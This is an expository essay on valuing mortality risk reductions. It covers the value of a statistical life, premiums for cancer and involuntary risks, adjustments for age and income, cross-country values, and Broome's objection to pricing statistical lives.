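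A good test of a preference is whether people keep it after they see how it depends on the description. Someone who pays extra for peace of mind may still want all twenty chemicals gone after learning that their risks add up to 1 in 100,000. Peace of mind is a real benefit, but an analyst should count it as relief from worry, not as additional lives saved. Someone who was confused by the small numbers would presumably change their answer. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues cite recent evidence that people think less narrowly when they see the outcomes of a gamble added up over a long period. This suggests that at least some of the disproportion comes from confusion, and it favours a constant rate for tiny risks.

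However, the constant rate used to correct people's mistakes is estimated from workers and survey respondents who may also be distorting probabilities. If the slope of 3.8 were right and applied to them, a measured VSL of $10 million would correspond to about $2.6 million without the distortion. Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt's caution about the 3.8 applies equally to the $2.6 million figure, and no agency makes such a correction. But an agency that dismisses people's reactions to one-in-a-million risks as errors has no obvious reason to assume that their reactions to 1-in-10,000 risks are free of error.

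## Involuntary risks and deaths from cancer

An agency that regulates air pollution, unsafe products or infections seldom has its own estimate of what people would pay to avoid those risks, so it uses one from another setting. Economists call this benefit transfer. A typical American estimate is based on the pay of workers who risk fatal accidents, but the agency may apply it to people who would have died of lung disease at home. In the simplest form of benefit transfer, which the OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* calls "naïve", the analyst uses the original figure unchanged.

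The estimated benefits of pollution rules depend heavily on whether it is legitimate to apply values estimated from wages to pollution deaths. EPA (2016) reported that prevented deaths made up over 90 percent of the monetary benefits of its air rules and over 80 percent for drinking-water standards. If the right value for pollution deaths were half the value from wages, the benefits of a typical air rule would fall by about 45 percent.

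### What the transfer assumes

Applying a value from one study unchanged to another risk assumes that the people at risk resemble the people studied. Cropper, Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions: Progress and Challenges*, point out that wage studies cover only people with jobs, mostly under 65, while pollution often kills older people (the next section covers age). Workers in dangerous jobs also probably demand less extra pay for taking risks than other people would, which would make the value from wage studies too low for everyone else.

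Using one value of a statistical life for every risk assumes that people care only about the probability of death, not where the danger comes from. A roofer chose the job, can take care on the roof and is paid for the risk. Someone who lives downwind of a power station may not have chosen the risk, and may have no way to reduce it and receive no compensation. The roofer's risk is also fairly well known from accident records, whereas experts' estimates of the risk from a new chemical or virus may differ by a factor of ten.

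Finally, applying the borrowed figure to cancer assumes that all deaths are equally bad. A fall kills at once, whereas a carcinogen may kill twenty years after exposure, following months of illness. The delay should lower the value of prevention and the illness should raise it, so the figure could be too high or too low.

In its 2025 chapter *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, the OECD tested for such differences by comparing estimates for many kinds of risk after allowing for income and method. Values averaged $2.2 million less for environmental hazards than for job risks, and $2.6 million less for viruses, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 percent interval for environmental hazards runs from $5.9 million less to $1.5 million more, so the test could have missed a very large difference and doesn't show that values for job risks can safely be applied to environmental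 hazards. A 2024 review of 19 Chinese surveys, which the OECD also describes, recommended $2.8 million for health risks, $1.2 million for environmental risks and $0.4 million for transport risks.

### Risks that people cannot choose or control

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people worry more about some dangers than the death toll would suggest, especially dangers that are involuntary, uncontrollable, new or poorly understood. Far fewer studies have measured how these qualities affect the amount people would pay to reduce a risk, and Hammitt collected the main ones.

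The most useful studies ask people to compare two risks directly. In 1995, Jones-Lee and Loomes found that respondents valued preventing a death in a subway accident 1.5 times as much as preventing a road death. The difference was associated with the feeling that subway passengers have no choice or control, not with the number of people who might die at once. In 2000, Subramanian and Cropper asked how many deaths from one hazard were as bad as a given number from another. They found differences of about a factor of two or less, again linked to control and choice. In 2006, Chilton and colleagues asked focus groups to compare murder, drowning, fires and several other causes of death. The value of preventing a death differed by up to a factor of five, and was higher for more dreaded deaths.

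Real events seem to change these values less than one might expect. After a major rail accident in Britain, people thought rail travel had become more dangerous, but the value they put on rail safety relative to road safety rose by only 20 percent. The British government did not adopt a rail premium. In July 2002 a minister told Parliament that the transport department valued each death prevented at £1.14 million for both road and rail (Hansard 2002).

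The evidence is against the common claim that fear of catastrophe is another reason for a higher value. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 studies in which people chose between a risk of many deaths at once and a risk of the same expected number of deaths spread out. People almost always preferred the more catastrophic option. One explanation is that they dislike singling out a few victims and would rather share a common fate.

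### Risks with unknown odds

A risk is ambiguous if nobody can say with confidence how likely it is. In theory, people who dislike ambiguity give extra weight to the worst estimate. This raises their VSL in much the same way as the dead-anyway effect, so the increase should be small for everyday risks.

Estimates of how much more people dislike a risk when its probability is uncertain vary widely. In 1991 Viscusi and colleagues told people that the chance of a nerve disease in one town was either 150 or 200 in a million, and asked what known risk in another town would be equally bad. The average answer was 178, or 2 percent above the midpoint of 175. When the two possibilities were 110 and 240, the average rose to 191, or 9 percent above the midpoint. The effect was much larger in a study of residents near an imaginary railway line for nuclear waste. Hammitt calculates from its results that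 people would want about 1.8 times as much compensation for a risk somewhere between zero and 2p as for a known risk of p. A third study, about salmonella in restaurants, mostly found that people would pay 1.1 to 2 times as much when inspectors disagreed about the odds, but the differences were not statistically significant. Its respondents would also pay $49 to remove a risk of 1 in 10 and $13 to remove one a million times smaller. Because their answers depended so little on the size of the risk, they are weak evidence about the effect of uncertainty.

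Infection combines most of these qualities. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, researchers telephoned about 1,500 people in Taiwan and asked what they would pay for a hypothetical vaccine. Their answers implied VSLs of $3 million to $12 million. A similar survey there two years earlier had implied VSLs of about $1.5 million to $2.2 million for fatal lung disease or lung cancer from air pollution.

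Hammitt takes this to suggest that people may value safety from a coronavirus at least twice as highly during an epidemic. That may be right, but the highest SARS values came from the smallest risk reductions, and the smallest was about a thirteenth of the largest. If the SARS survey had the same scope problems that Navrud and colleagues found in other surveys, a thirteenfold difference in risk would be expected to change the VSL by a factor of three to five. The SARS values differed by a factor of four. The difference between the SARS and lung disease values may therefore partly reflect the sizes of risk that each survey used.

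Hammitt concludes that monetary values may be larger for more feared risks, "perhaps by a factor of two or more", but that the evidence on how large the adjustment should be is weak. He also asks whether a value stated during an epidemic reflects considered judgement or panic. On this evidence, an adjustment of up to 1.5 for lack of choice and control seems defensible. Multiplying separate factors for dread, ambiguity and involuntariness does not seem defensible, because the same risks tend to score highly on all three and the studies don't separate their effects.

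### What governments have done about cancer

Cancer is the one cause of death for which governments have seriously considered a special value. In 2001 HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, valued preventing a death at about £1 million in general and twice that for cancer, which it considered the only cause for which people would pay a premium. The European Commission recommended a multiplier of 1.5 the same year. In *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions*, McDonald, Chilton and colleagues (2016) trace HSE's doubling partly to a 1985 British survey in which people would pay almost twice as much to prevent cancer deaths as to prevent the same number of road deaths. HSE said it planned research to check its figure, and later funded the study by McDonald and colleagues. HSE's current list of appraisal values has a single figure for fatal injuries and refers readers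 to a separate report for the costs of work-related cancer.

The United States came close to adopting a premium for cancer. In *An SAB Report on EPA's White Paper* (2000), the EPA Science Advisory Board found good enough evidence only for an adjustment for delay, which would lower the value. In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions for Environmental Policy* (2010), EPA proposed a placeholder "cancer differential" of 50 percent while it did more research. The board now agreed that values are not "one size fits all" and endorsed different values for different risks. But EPA's next white paper, in 2016, recommended no adjustment for the type of risk and left the matter for future work. According to *Estimated values of avoiding cancer risks by cancer site and population*, regulators' standard practice is still to apply the VSL to deaths from cancer, and economists still debate whether to add a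 premium.

### Studies for and against a premium

Survey estimates of the relative value of preventing a cancer death vary widely. McDonald and colleagues list an American survey in which preventing a cancer death was worth three times as much as preventing a road death if the cancer appeared after five years, and 1.5 times as much if it appeared after 25. Surveys in Italy and the Czech Republic gave ratios of about 1.9 and 2.5. In a 2014 American survey, Viscusi, Huber and Bell found a premium of 21 percent for fatal bladder cancer after allowing for a ten-year delay.

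Other surveys found no clear premium for cancer. An American survey from 1996 gave a ratio of exactly one for lymph cancer. In 2010, Hammitt and Haninger found no significant difference between cancer and other causes of death, including road accidents. In Taiwan, Hammitt and Liu's estimate for cancer was a third higher than for other chronic disease, but the difference could have been chance. Canadians valued protection from cancer in their drinking water less than protection from microbes. *All cancers are not created equal* also lists a 2020 study by Jin and colleagues among those that found no significant difference. Three American studies of homes near environmental cancer risks found no premium in house prices either.

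In the OECD's regressions on pooled evidence, estimates from studies that mention cancer are $1.6 million to $2.1 million higher, a moderate premium, and cancer is the only type of risk with a consistent effect. The 95 percent interval runs from $0.5 million to $3.6 million in the simplest model and just includes zero in the most demanding one. The OECD still advises against a universal premium because cancers differ greatly in severity and treatment, and many of the original studies don't record which cancer they asked about. It recommends adjusting the VSL only for income.

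The estimated cancer premium also depends on what cancer is compared with. Olofsson, Gerdtham and colleagues, in *Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life*, surveyed 500 Swedes and found that the value of a statistical life was 92 to 113 percent higher for two cancers than for road accidents. But it was also 73 percent higher for sudden cardiac arrest and 118 percent higher for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Cardiac arrest involves no long illness, so dread of a slow death can't explain why its value was so much higher than that for road accidents. Perhaps people put an unusually low value on road safety because they feel in control of their cars. If so, much of the cancer premium in surveys that use road accidents for comparison reflects that low value, and an agency whose baseline doesn't come from road accidents should not add the full premium.

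### Separating delay, illness and dread

McDonald and colleagues suspected that the surveys disagree because they describe different cancers. Some respondents had to imagine a death in two years and others a death in twenty, and some read detailed accounts of the symptoms while others were told almost nothing. The proposed remedy is to split the ratio into two parts:

C / R = (1 + x) / (1 + r)^n

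C is the value of preventing an expected death from cancer, R is the same value for a sudden road death, and n is how many years later the cancer death comes. The premium x covers illness and dread, and r is the yearly rate at which people discount a later death.

The researchers estimated x and r by interviewing 157 people in Newcastle, aged 30 to 50, in sessions lasting almost two hours. Each person chose between a small increase in the risk of dying on the road and a small increase in the risk of dying of cancer. The researchers then raised the chosen risk until the person switched to the other. Someone who switches when the added road risk is twice the added cancer risk regards the cancer death as twice as bad. The choices don't involve money, which avoids some of the trouble people have in pricing tiny probabilities.

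When both deaths occurred in the same year and the cancer death followed twelve months of illness, people regarded it as more than nine times as bad as the road death. Illness seems to account for most of this difference. When both the road victim and the cancer patient were ill for one or two weeks, the ratio was 0.94 (interval 0.61 to 1.45), so the word "cancer" had no measurable effect, though a modest effect is still possible. People regarded a year of illness before death as about eight times as bad as six months.

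Delay, however, strongly reduced the ratio. Relative to a road death in two years, the ratio was 0.81 for a cancer death in ten years and 0.28 for one in 25 years. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives (1 + r)^15, so r is 7.37 percent a year. Putting that back into the formula gives a premium of 43 percent.

The 43 percent looks reasonable compared with other studies but is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. The same people rated cancer nine times as bad when the deaths came at the same time, which implies a premium of over 800 percent. These results conflict because the answers don't follow a constant discount rate. People rated cancer in two years 22 times as bad as cancer in ten years, but only 26 times as bad as cancer in 25 years. That is a discount of about 47 percent a year between years two and ten, and about 1 percent a year between years ten and 25. The researchers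 removed some extreme answers, including any from people who regarded one death as at least 600,000 times as bad as the other. The 43 percent and the 7.37 percent are therefore best used together, for cancers that kill ten to 25 years after exposure. They are of little use for a cancer that kills within a year or two.

The survey is better evidence for its main idea, that no single multiplier can suit every cancer. In the researchers' fullest model, a cancer that kills after five years with two years of illness is about 3.2 times as bad as an immediate road death, while one that kills after 20 years with six months of illness is a tenth as bad as the road death.

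An agency can also leave the VSL unchanged and add the cost of illness separately, as the OECD recommended in 2012. One obstacle was the lack of good estimates of the value of avoiding the illness itself. In the 2026 survey by Herrera-Araujo and colleagues, people in ten countries stated what they would pay to avoid the physical, emotional and economic burdens of cancer. But the survey concerns patients who survive, whose illness may be quite unlike the last year of someone who dies. An agency should not add illness costs to a premium that already includes them.

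### A premium and a delay in one example

Suppose a rule lowers 100,000 workers' exposure to a carcinogen this year and cuts each worker's chance of eventually dying of cancer by 1 in 100,000. The rule prevents one expected death. If the VSL for sudden accidents is $10 million, a 43 percent premium raises the value to $14.3 million. The agency then discounts this for the years between exposure and death. The table shows the results at the survey's discount rate of 7.37 percent and at 3 percent, a more conventional rate for public projects.

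| Years from exposure to death | Value at 7.37 percent | Value at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14.3 million | $14.3 million |
| 5 | $10.0 million | $12.3 million |
| 10 | $7.0 million | $10.6 million |
| 20 | $3.4 million | $7.9 million |

At the higher rate, a five-year delay cancels the premium, and a cancer death delayed by 20 years counts about a third as much as a sudden death. At 3 percent, the premium lasts about 12 years. HSE's old doubling would last just under 10 years at the higher rate and 23 years at 3 percent. Cancers caused by work typically take 5 to 25 years to appear, so for many of them an agency that ignores both the premium and the delay will get closer to the right answer than one that includes only the premium. The discount rate matters at least as much as the premium but has been debated much less.

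### Whether an imposed risk calls for compensation

Some critics think that a premium does not address their main objection. They argue that if a factory endangers its neighbours without asking them, the relevant sum is what the neighbours would demand to accept the danger, not what they would pay to remove it, because asking what they would pay treats the factory as if it had a right to pollute.

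This principle is persuasive where someone else gains by creating the danger, but it doesn't apply to every involuntary risk. When households pay for cleaner tap water through their own bills, they are buying safety, and their willingness to pay measures whether it is worth the price to them.

Valuing an involuntary risk by the compensation people would accept to bear it, instead of what they would pay to avoid it, changes the VSL less than supporters of this approach might hope. In theory, the two sums should be almost equal for small risks, though one can be several times the other for a risk of 1 in 100. Wage studies also measure compensation already, so an agency that uses a wage-based VSL for pollution is using the price at which some people agreed to bear a risk.

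Wage studies estimate the VSL from workers who agreed to take a risk. Suppose 80 of 100 people would accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $1,000 and the other 20 would want $5,000. An employer with a few dozen dangerous jobs can fill them from the 80 at a premium of $1,000, which implies a VSL of $10 million. A factory chimney exposes all 100, and their average price is $1,800, which implies a VSL of $18 million. This is the strongest reason to expect that values from wages are too low for imposed risks. The remedy is to study the people who are exposed, since the 20 cautious ones would also pay more than the others to avoid a small risk. Measuring the compensation people would require for a risk, instead of what they would pay to avoid it, would not help if the estimates still came from the same workers.

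A larger value would not give the neighbours any money or any say, either. Cost-benefit analysis counts the compensation they would want, but they don't receive it, and HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) rules out using its guidance for compensation claims. The document addresses imposed risks in other ways, by listing involuntary exposure as a reason for the government to step in and telling officials to assess public concern separately from the monetary benefits. It also describes the British legal rule that employers must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the reduction in risk. That rule favours the people in danger without requiring anyone to decide how much more their lives are worth because the risk was involuntary.

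## Adjusting for age, income and country

Air pollution and infections kill mostly older people. *A Tale of the Tails*, by Kniesner and Viscusi, reports that people over 65 made up 76 percent of the expected deaths in the US government's 2003 analysis of Clear Skies, a plan to cut air pollution. An agency can value all those deaths at the same VSL or use the value of a statistical life year (VSLY), the value per expected year of life gained.

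### From a value per death to a value per year

Analysts usually calculate the VSLY by spreading the VSL over a person's remaining years:

VSLY = r·VSL / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

Here L is remaining life expectancy in years and r is the yearly discount rate. Lenders use the same formula to turn a loan into equal annual repayments. With a VSL of $10 million, 39 years left and a discount rate of 3 percent, the VSLY is about $438,000, compared with $256,000 without discounting. Discounting raises the figure because it divides the $10 million by the equivalent of about 23 years instead of 39.

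*Annexe 5* justifies dividing the VSL this way. Suppose 10,000 people with 40 years left each avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year. Each person's life expectancy rises by 40/10,000 of a year, or about a day and a half, and the group as a whole gains 40 years. If the group would pay $10 million for this, it would pay $250,000 per year gained. The VSL is not the value of one person's whole life, so the report warns against the more tempting argument that it must be the sum of the values of the years in a life.

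An analyst who applies one value of a statistical life year (VSLY) to everybody assumes that a year is worth the same to an 80-year-old as to a 40-year-old, and that it doesn't matter how people gain the year. In the theoretical model in *Annexe 5*, a 40-year-old values a year of life expectancy gained from a small permanent cut in annual risk about 0.6 times as much as a year gained from a cut in this year's risk, because the benefit of a permanent cut arrives later. The difference disappears if the analyst discounts life expectancy at the rate people apply to their own future well-being, which requires knowing that rate.

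### Estimates of the value of a life year

Solum (2026), in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, reports new estimates by Viscusi that put the VSLY at $600,000 to $800,000 at a 3 percent discount rate. Viscusi used wages and fatality rates by industry and occupation, and adjusting the fatality rates for age gave somewhat lower values. The usual method divides the VSL by discounted remaining life years. Viscusi also estimated the value of a discounted life year directly, which gave higher results. The VSLY more than doubles at a 10 percent discount rate and is substantially lower without discounting. For someone with 39 years left, $600,000 to $800,000 a year corresponds to a VSL of roughly $14 million to $18 million, which ranges from about the current official US values to well above them.

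Kniesner and Viscusi report a lower average of $516,000 in 2022 dollars, also estimated from wages. Hammitt and Tuncel (2023) obtained about $500,000 from a survey in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*.

*The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha, 2024), which used older Americans' medical spending to estimate an average VSL of about $1 million at age 67, implies a far lower VSLY of about $70,000 in the late sixties, $40,000 in the mid-seventies and $20,000 in the early nineties. The uncertainty range for the late sixties extends up to $400,000. In the wage data, by contrast, the VSL is still $9.4 million at age 62, and the VSLY is higher at that age than at 39. People's attitudes are unlikely to change so much in five years, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in method.

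### A 40-year-old and an 80-year-old

Kniesner and Viscusi give remaining life expectancies of 39 years at age 40, 11.6 years at 75 and 6.1 years at 85, so nine years is a reasonable estimate for an 80-year-old. If a measure lowers a person's risk of death this year by 1 in 10,000, it is worth $1,000 to a 40-year-old or an 80-year-old under a constant VSL of $10 million. Under a constant VSLY of $438,000, it is still worth $1,000 to the 40-year-old but only $341 to the 80-year-old.

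The table repeats the calculation for three discount rates, always starting from a VSL of $10 million at age 40.

| Discount rate | VSLY at age 40 | VSL at age 80 if the VSLY is constant | VSLY at age 80 if the VSL is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $256,000 | $2.3 million | $1.11 million |
| 3 percent | $438,000 | $3.4 million | $1.28 million |
| 10 percent | $1.02 million | $5.9 million | $1.74 million |

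The choice between a constant VSL and a constant VSLY can reverse a decision. Suppose an agency can prevent either one expected death among 40-year-olds or two among 80-year-olds. It should protect the 80-year-olds under a constant VSL, for a benefit of $20 million instead of $10 million, but the 40-year-olds under a constant VSLY at 3 percent, because preventing the two older deaths is then worth only $6.8 million.

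Even with a constant VSL, the value of a lasting measure depends on age. Hammitt calculates that, without discounting, a permanent cut of the same size in everyone's annual risk is worth more than three times as much to a 40-year-old as to a 75-year-old, who will benefit for fewer years. But many measures remove a fixed share of each person's risk, which gives older people a larger cut because risk rises steeply with age. Such a measure is worth only 1.4 times as much to the 40-year-old without discounting, and at a 3 percent interest rate it is worth more to the 75-year-old.

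### Whether the VSL falls in old age

Theory doesn't settle how the VSL changes with age. An older person has fewer years to gain, which reduces the difference in utility between living and dying. But money may matter less to someone who has fewer years to save for and is more likely to die anyway. In the models Hammitt collected, the VSL at 40 is between 1.9 and 12.5 times the VSL at 75. The highest ratio comes from a model in which people cannot borrow against future earnings.

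In Kniesner and Viscusi's wage estimates, the VSL rises from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62. Evidence for later ages comes mostly from surveys. In a 2007 review of 26 surveys, Alan Krupnick found that 14 showed a significantly lower VSL after 65, mostly by 20 to 35 percent, while the other 12 showed no significant difference or a higher value. A constant value per statistical life-year, discounted at 3 percent, would lower the VSL by 58 percent between ages 40 and 75, which is more than most of these surveys support.

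In *Health Risk and the Value of Life*, Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2023) model people's choices over a lifetime and find that sick adults would pay over twice as much as healthy ones per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by health). Older people are more often ill, which is another reason to doubt that one value per year suits everybody. A moderate reduction for people over 70 fits the surveys better than either a constant VSL or a constant VSLY, but the evidence is too uneven to say how large the reduction should be.

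The US environmental agency tried such a reduction in its Clear Skies analysis, lowering the VSL by 37 percent for people over 65 based on a 1985 British survey. It abandoned this "senior discount" after a public outcry. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* describes how the White House advised agencies in the same year not to vary the VSL by age, but to use a larger VSLY for senior citizens. The last column of the table shows that these two recommendations are consistent. The dispute returned during the COVID-19 pandemic.

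Regulators have also tried to adjust the VSL for children. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling it, citing surveys in which parents often said they would pay more to protect a child than themselves. The commission had already used the doubled value to assess a rule on window-blind cords. The rule's costs still exceeded its benefits, and a federal court later overturned it. Kniesner and Viscusi object that the doubled value would be $24.6 million the day before a person's eighteenth birthday, four times the wage-based estimate for an 18-year-old. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises against any adjustment for age, including for children, although in 2012 the OECD recommended a VSL for children 1.5 to 2 times that for adults.

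### How fast the VSL rises with income

Most guidance adjusts for income, at least between countries and over time. Estimates of the income elasticity depend heavily on which people researchers compare. The figures in the table come from Hammitt's review and the OECD.

| Comparison | Income elasticity |
|---|---|
| Richer and poorer respondents within a survey | Mostly below 1, often below 0.5 |
| Pooled surveys from many countries | 0.7 to 0.9, 0.94 to 1.05, or 1.33 to 1.45 |
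| Pooled wage studies | About 0.5 to 1.0 |
| US wages, 1940 to 1980 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Surveys in Chengdu, China, in 2005 and 2016 | 3.0 |
| Surveys in the Czech Republic, five years apart | 0.77 |

Surveys may give low income elasticities partly because random errors in reported incomes pull the estimate towards zero. In wage studies, economists can't simply add income to the regression because pay is the outcome being explained, so most compare results across studies instead. One study compared workers at different levels of pay and found an elasticity of 1.2 in the top tenth and 2.2 in the bottom tenth.

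The elasticity seems to be higher among poorer people. Viscusi and Masterman, in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and slightly more than 1 for other countries. Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, suggest that this is because poorer people must spend a larger share of their income on necessities and have less left for safety.

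Comparisons over time give the highest income elasticities, but they attribute the whole change in the VSL to income, and people may also have become more cautious for other reasons. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2021) found elasticities of 2 to 5 in Taiwanese wage data from 1982 to 1997. But workers choose a job's pay and danger together, so their attitudes to risk affect their income as well as being affected by it. Correcting for this lowered the elasticity to between 0.65 and 0.91. The very high figures are therefore weak evidence, and an elasticity of about 1 is a reasonable default for comparing countries.

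Even moderate differences in income elasticity matter over long periods. The EPA assumed an elasticity of 0.4 when it updated its VSL from 1990 to 2013. At that elasticity, a 30 percent rise in real incomes raises the VSL by only 11 percent. The OECD recommends an elasticity of 1 for future years too, with discounting afterwards. With 2 percent income growth and a 3 percent discount rate, preventing a death 50 years from now is worth 61 percent as much as preventing one today, compared with 23 percent without the adjustment for growth.

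### The WHO team's values for 182 countries

Very few studies have measured the VSL in poor countries. Pega and colleagues count 17 from countries in the two lowest of the World Bank's four income groups, so in January 2026 they published values that they had extrapolated from the United States. They call the method interim and say that nobody should cite it as the WHO's recommended one. The formula is

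VSL in country = US VSL × (income in country / US income)^E

where E is the income elasticity and income means gross national income per head. They measure income in international dollars (Int$), each of which buys in any country what a US dollar buys in the United States. The US VSL of Int$13.43 million is 156 times US income of Int$85,980. With an elasticity of 1, every country's VSL is therefore 156 times its income per head.

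The team calculated a population-weighted global average of Int$3.76 million for 2024. The average ranges from Int$0.36 million in low-income countries to Int$10.29 million in high-income ones. For later years, they scaled each country's value by its projected economic growth, which raises the global average to Int$9.77 million and the low-income average to Int$2.84 million by 2100. These projections are highly uncertain because they assume that growth follows a "middle of the road" scenario from climate research for 75 years.

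The elasticity greatly affects the estimates for poor countries, because the extrapolation covers a large gap in income. The next table applies the team's formula to a country with an income of Int$2,300 per head, about the average for the low-income group.

| Elasticity | VSL | Payment to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk | Share of a year's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Int$2.2 million | Int$220 | 9.5 percent |
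| 1.0 | Int$359,000 | Int$36 | 1.6 percent |
| 1.2 | Int$174,000 | Int$17 | 0.8 percent |
| 1.5 | Int$59,000 | Int$6 | 0.3 percent |

An elasticity of 0.5 is plausible among Americans but not here, since hardly anyone so poor would spend a tenth of their income on such a small gain in safety. As an alternative, Pega and colleagues use 1.5 for low-income countries, which lowers that group's average VSL from Int$0.36 million to Int$0.06 million. They also set a minimum VSL of 20 times income per head, reasoning that the VSL should exceed a person's future earnings.

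The elasticity matters less when the starting value comes from countries with closer incomes. The OECD scales from the average of each country's own income group and gets about $240,000 for Tanzania with an elasticity of 1, or $127,000 with 1.5. Raising the elasticity this way cuts the value by about half, compared with five-sixths when the WHO team starts from the American value. For rich Luxembourg, the OECD gets $19.2 million with an elasticity of 1 and $12.1 million with 0.5.

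### The objection that richer lives count for more

On the WHO team's main figures, preventing a death in a high-income country is worth almost 29 times as much as preventing one in a low-income country. A global fund that followed these values would pay $5 million to prevent a death in a rich country but refuse to pay $500,000 to prevent one in a poor country, which many people would find unacceptable.

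Robinson and colleagues defend the differences because they reflect what people would choose for themselves. At the US value, removing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would be worth about Int$1,340, more than half a year's income in the country in the table. A government that spent its citizens' money at that rate would leave them far less for food and schooling than they would want. This defence is good when the people protected also pay, but much weaker when someone else pays or causes the danger, as when emissions from rich countries harm people in poor ones. The victims' poverty then limits what they would pay to avoid the harm, but it is no reason to do less to protect them.

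Governments avoid part of the problem by using one value for everyone in the country. The OECD suggests that a single value may also suit groups of countries that make policy together, such as the European Union, and policies on shared problems such as climate change. But national values treat people with the same income differently depending on where they live. An American who earns $20,000 a year counts at the full US value, while someone in a country where the average income is Int$20,000 counts at less than a quarter of it. A uniform value can also make poor citizens pay, through higher prices, for more safety than they would have bought.

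Distributional weights deal with the objection more directly, by counting a dollar as worth more when a poorer person gains or loses it. If the weight is inversely proportional to income, a dollar in the country with an income of Int$2,300 counts about 37 times as much as a dollar in the United States, which raises the country's VSL from Int$359,000 to the American figure of Int$13.43 million. But the same weight applies to costs, so if local people pay for their own protection, costs and benefits both rise by a factor of 37 and the decision stays the same. The weights change the decision only when those who pay and those who benefit have different incomes, which is also when the argument from respect for people's choices is weakest.

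The OECD leaves weights out because economists disagree about their rationale and how to apply them. Pega and colleagues say analysts must at least show the benefits and costs separately for richer and poorer people.

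## Adding up small risks in public decisions

To put a money value on a safety rule, an agency estimates how much the rule changes each person's chance of dying, adds up the changes to get an expected number of deaths, and multiplies by the VSL:

benefit = VSL × number of people × average cut in risk

Suppose a rule lowers the annual risk of death by 1 in a million for each of 20 million people and costs $150 million a year. It prevents an expected 20 deaths a year. If preventing each death is valued at $10 million, the annual benefit is $200 million, which exceeds the cost by $50 million.

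The hard part is usually estimating the change in risk. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a November 2026 analysis by the economic research institute Resources for the Future, covers the repeal of US greenhouse gas standards for cars and power plants. The researchers modeled the car market and the power grid to estimate how much extra pollution the repeal would cause. They then estimated how this would change air quality, including hundreds of miles downwind, and how many people would die early as a result. They estimated that the completed and proposed rollbacks would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, and that the repeal would lose about $780 billion in health benefits.

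The multiplication takes no account of who dies or whether they die together.

### Three ways to expect ten deaths

If a million people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the expected number of deaths is ten, but the risk could take very different forms.

| Case | What happens | Number of deaths | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | Each person's danger is unrelated to anyone else's | 5 to 15, about 92 percent of the time | About 1 in 22,000 |
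| Lottery | Exactly ten people, picked at random, will die | Always 10 | None |
| Shared disaster | Everyone dies together or nobody does | Almost always 0, otherwise 1 million | 99,999 in 100,000 |

At $10 million per expected death, an analyst values removing any of these risks at $100 million.

The argument for a single price is that each person's prospects are the same in all three cases. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk has no selfish reason to pay more or less depending on what happens to the neighbours. Suppose the government considered the shared disaster worse and charged everyone $20 to turn it into independent risks. Each person would then have $20 less and the same chance of dying, so by their own standards the policy would harm all of them.

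This argument assumes that people care only about their own money and survival. Parents who want to provide for their children have a reason to fear the shared disaster more, because the children would die in it too. The VSL formula includes the utility of leaving a bequest, but not the chance that the heirs die at the same time.

### Broome's objection

Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, objected that small risks look cheap only because nobody yet knows who will die. He began with the compensation test that Mishan used, in which the winners must be able to compensate the losers. No sum can compensate a person for immediate death if they cannot leave the money to anyone. By this test, a known death has an infinite cost, which no benefit can outweigh. Mishan avoided this result by counting the finite sum that people would accept for a small extra risk of death.

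Broome thought this took unfair advantage of people's ignorance. In one of his examples, a sealed box holds a computer's list of the people who will die. The project passes while the box is shut but would fail as soon as someone opened it. In another, the government knows the names but can still compensate everyone cheaply because it has not told the victims. In a third, the standard method ranks a project that will kill a thousand unknown people above one that will kill a single known person.

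The lottery is almost exactly the case Broome had in mind. A million people might accept $100 each to let the project go ahead, for a total of $100 million. If they then learned which ten of them would die, those ten would refuse any offer, although the project had not changed. Broome's objection applies almost as well to the independent risks, where some deaths are nearly certain. It is much weaker against the shared disaster, which will probably have no victims to identify.

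Broome thought money was a poor measure of the loss of a life. He did not conclude that life has infinite value or that governments must reject every project that kills someone. No number of roses would make up for a serious injury, but that does not make the injury infinitely bad. In his view, the compensation test can show that a project is good if everyone receives full compensation, but it cannot show that a project is bad. It therefore cannot be used to judge any project that causes deaths.

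Most safety rules prevent deaths, and people would pay more in total for such a rule when they don't know whom it will save. If the ten people a rule would save knew who they were, they could pay no more than they had. At the estimated gunpoint value of $251,000 each, they would pay about $2.5 million in total. A million people who don't know which ten will be saved would pay $100 million.

### Identified and statistical lives

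Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, reproduce Broome's paradox without any infinite sums. They imagine two people who have no heirs and for whom every extra dollar is worth the same. The compensation each needs for an added risk x is

C(x) = x·w / (s − x)

where w is wealth and s is the initial chance of survival. For illustration, suppose each person has $100,000 and would otherwise be certain to survive. A project pays each of them $12,000 but adds an average risk of 10 percent. If neither knows their own risk, each needs $11,111 and the project passes. If they learn that one faces a 20 percent risk and the other faces none, the person in danger needs $25,000 and the other needs nothing. The average is now $12,500, and the project fails.

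The two people's total expected utility is the same either way, and in both situations the project raises it. The compensation changes because of the dead-anyway effect, which makes money worth less to the person in danger. Broome makes a similar point in a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, and concludes that compensation is a poor measure of the value of a risk.

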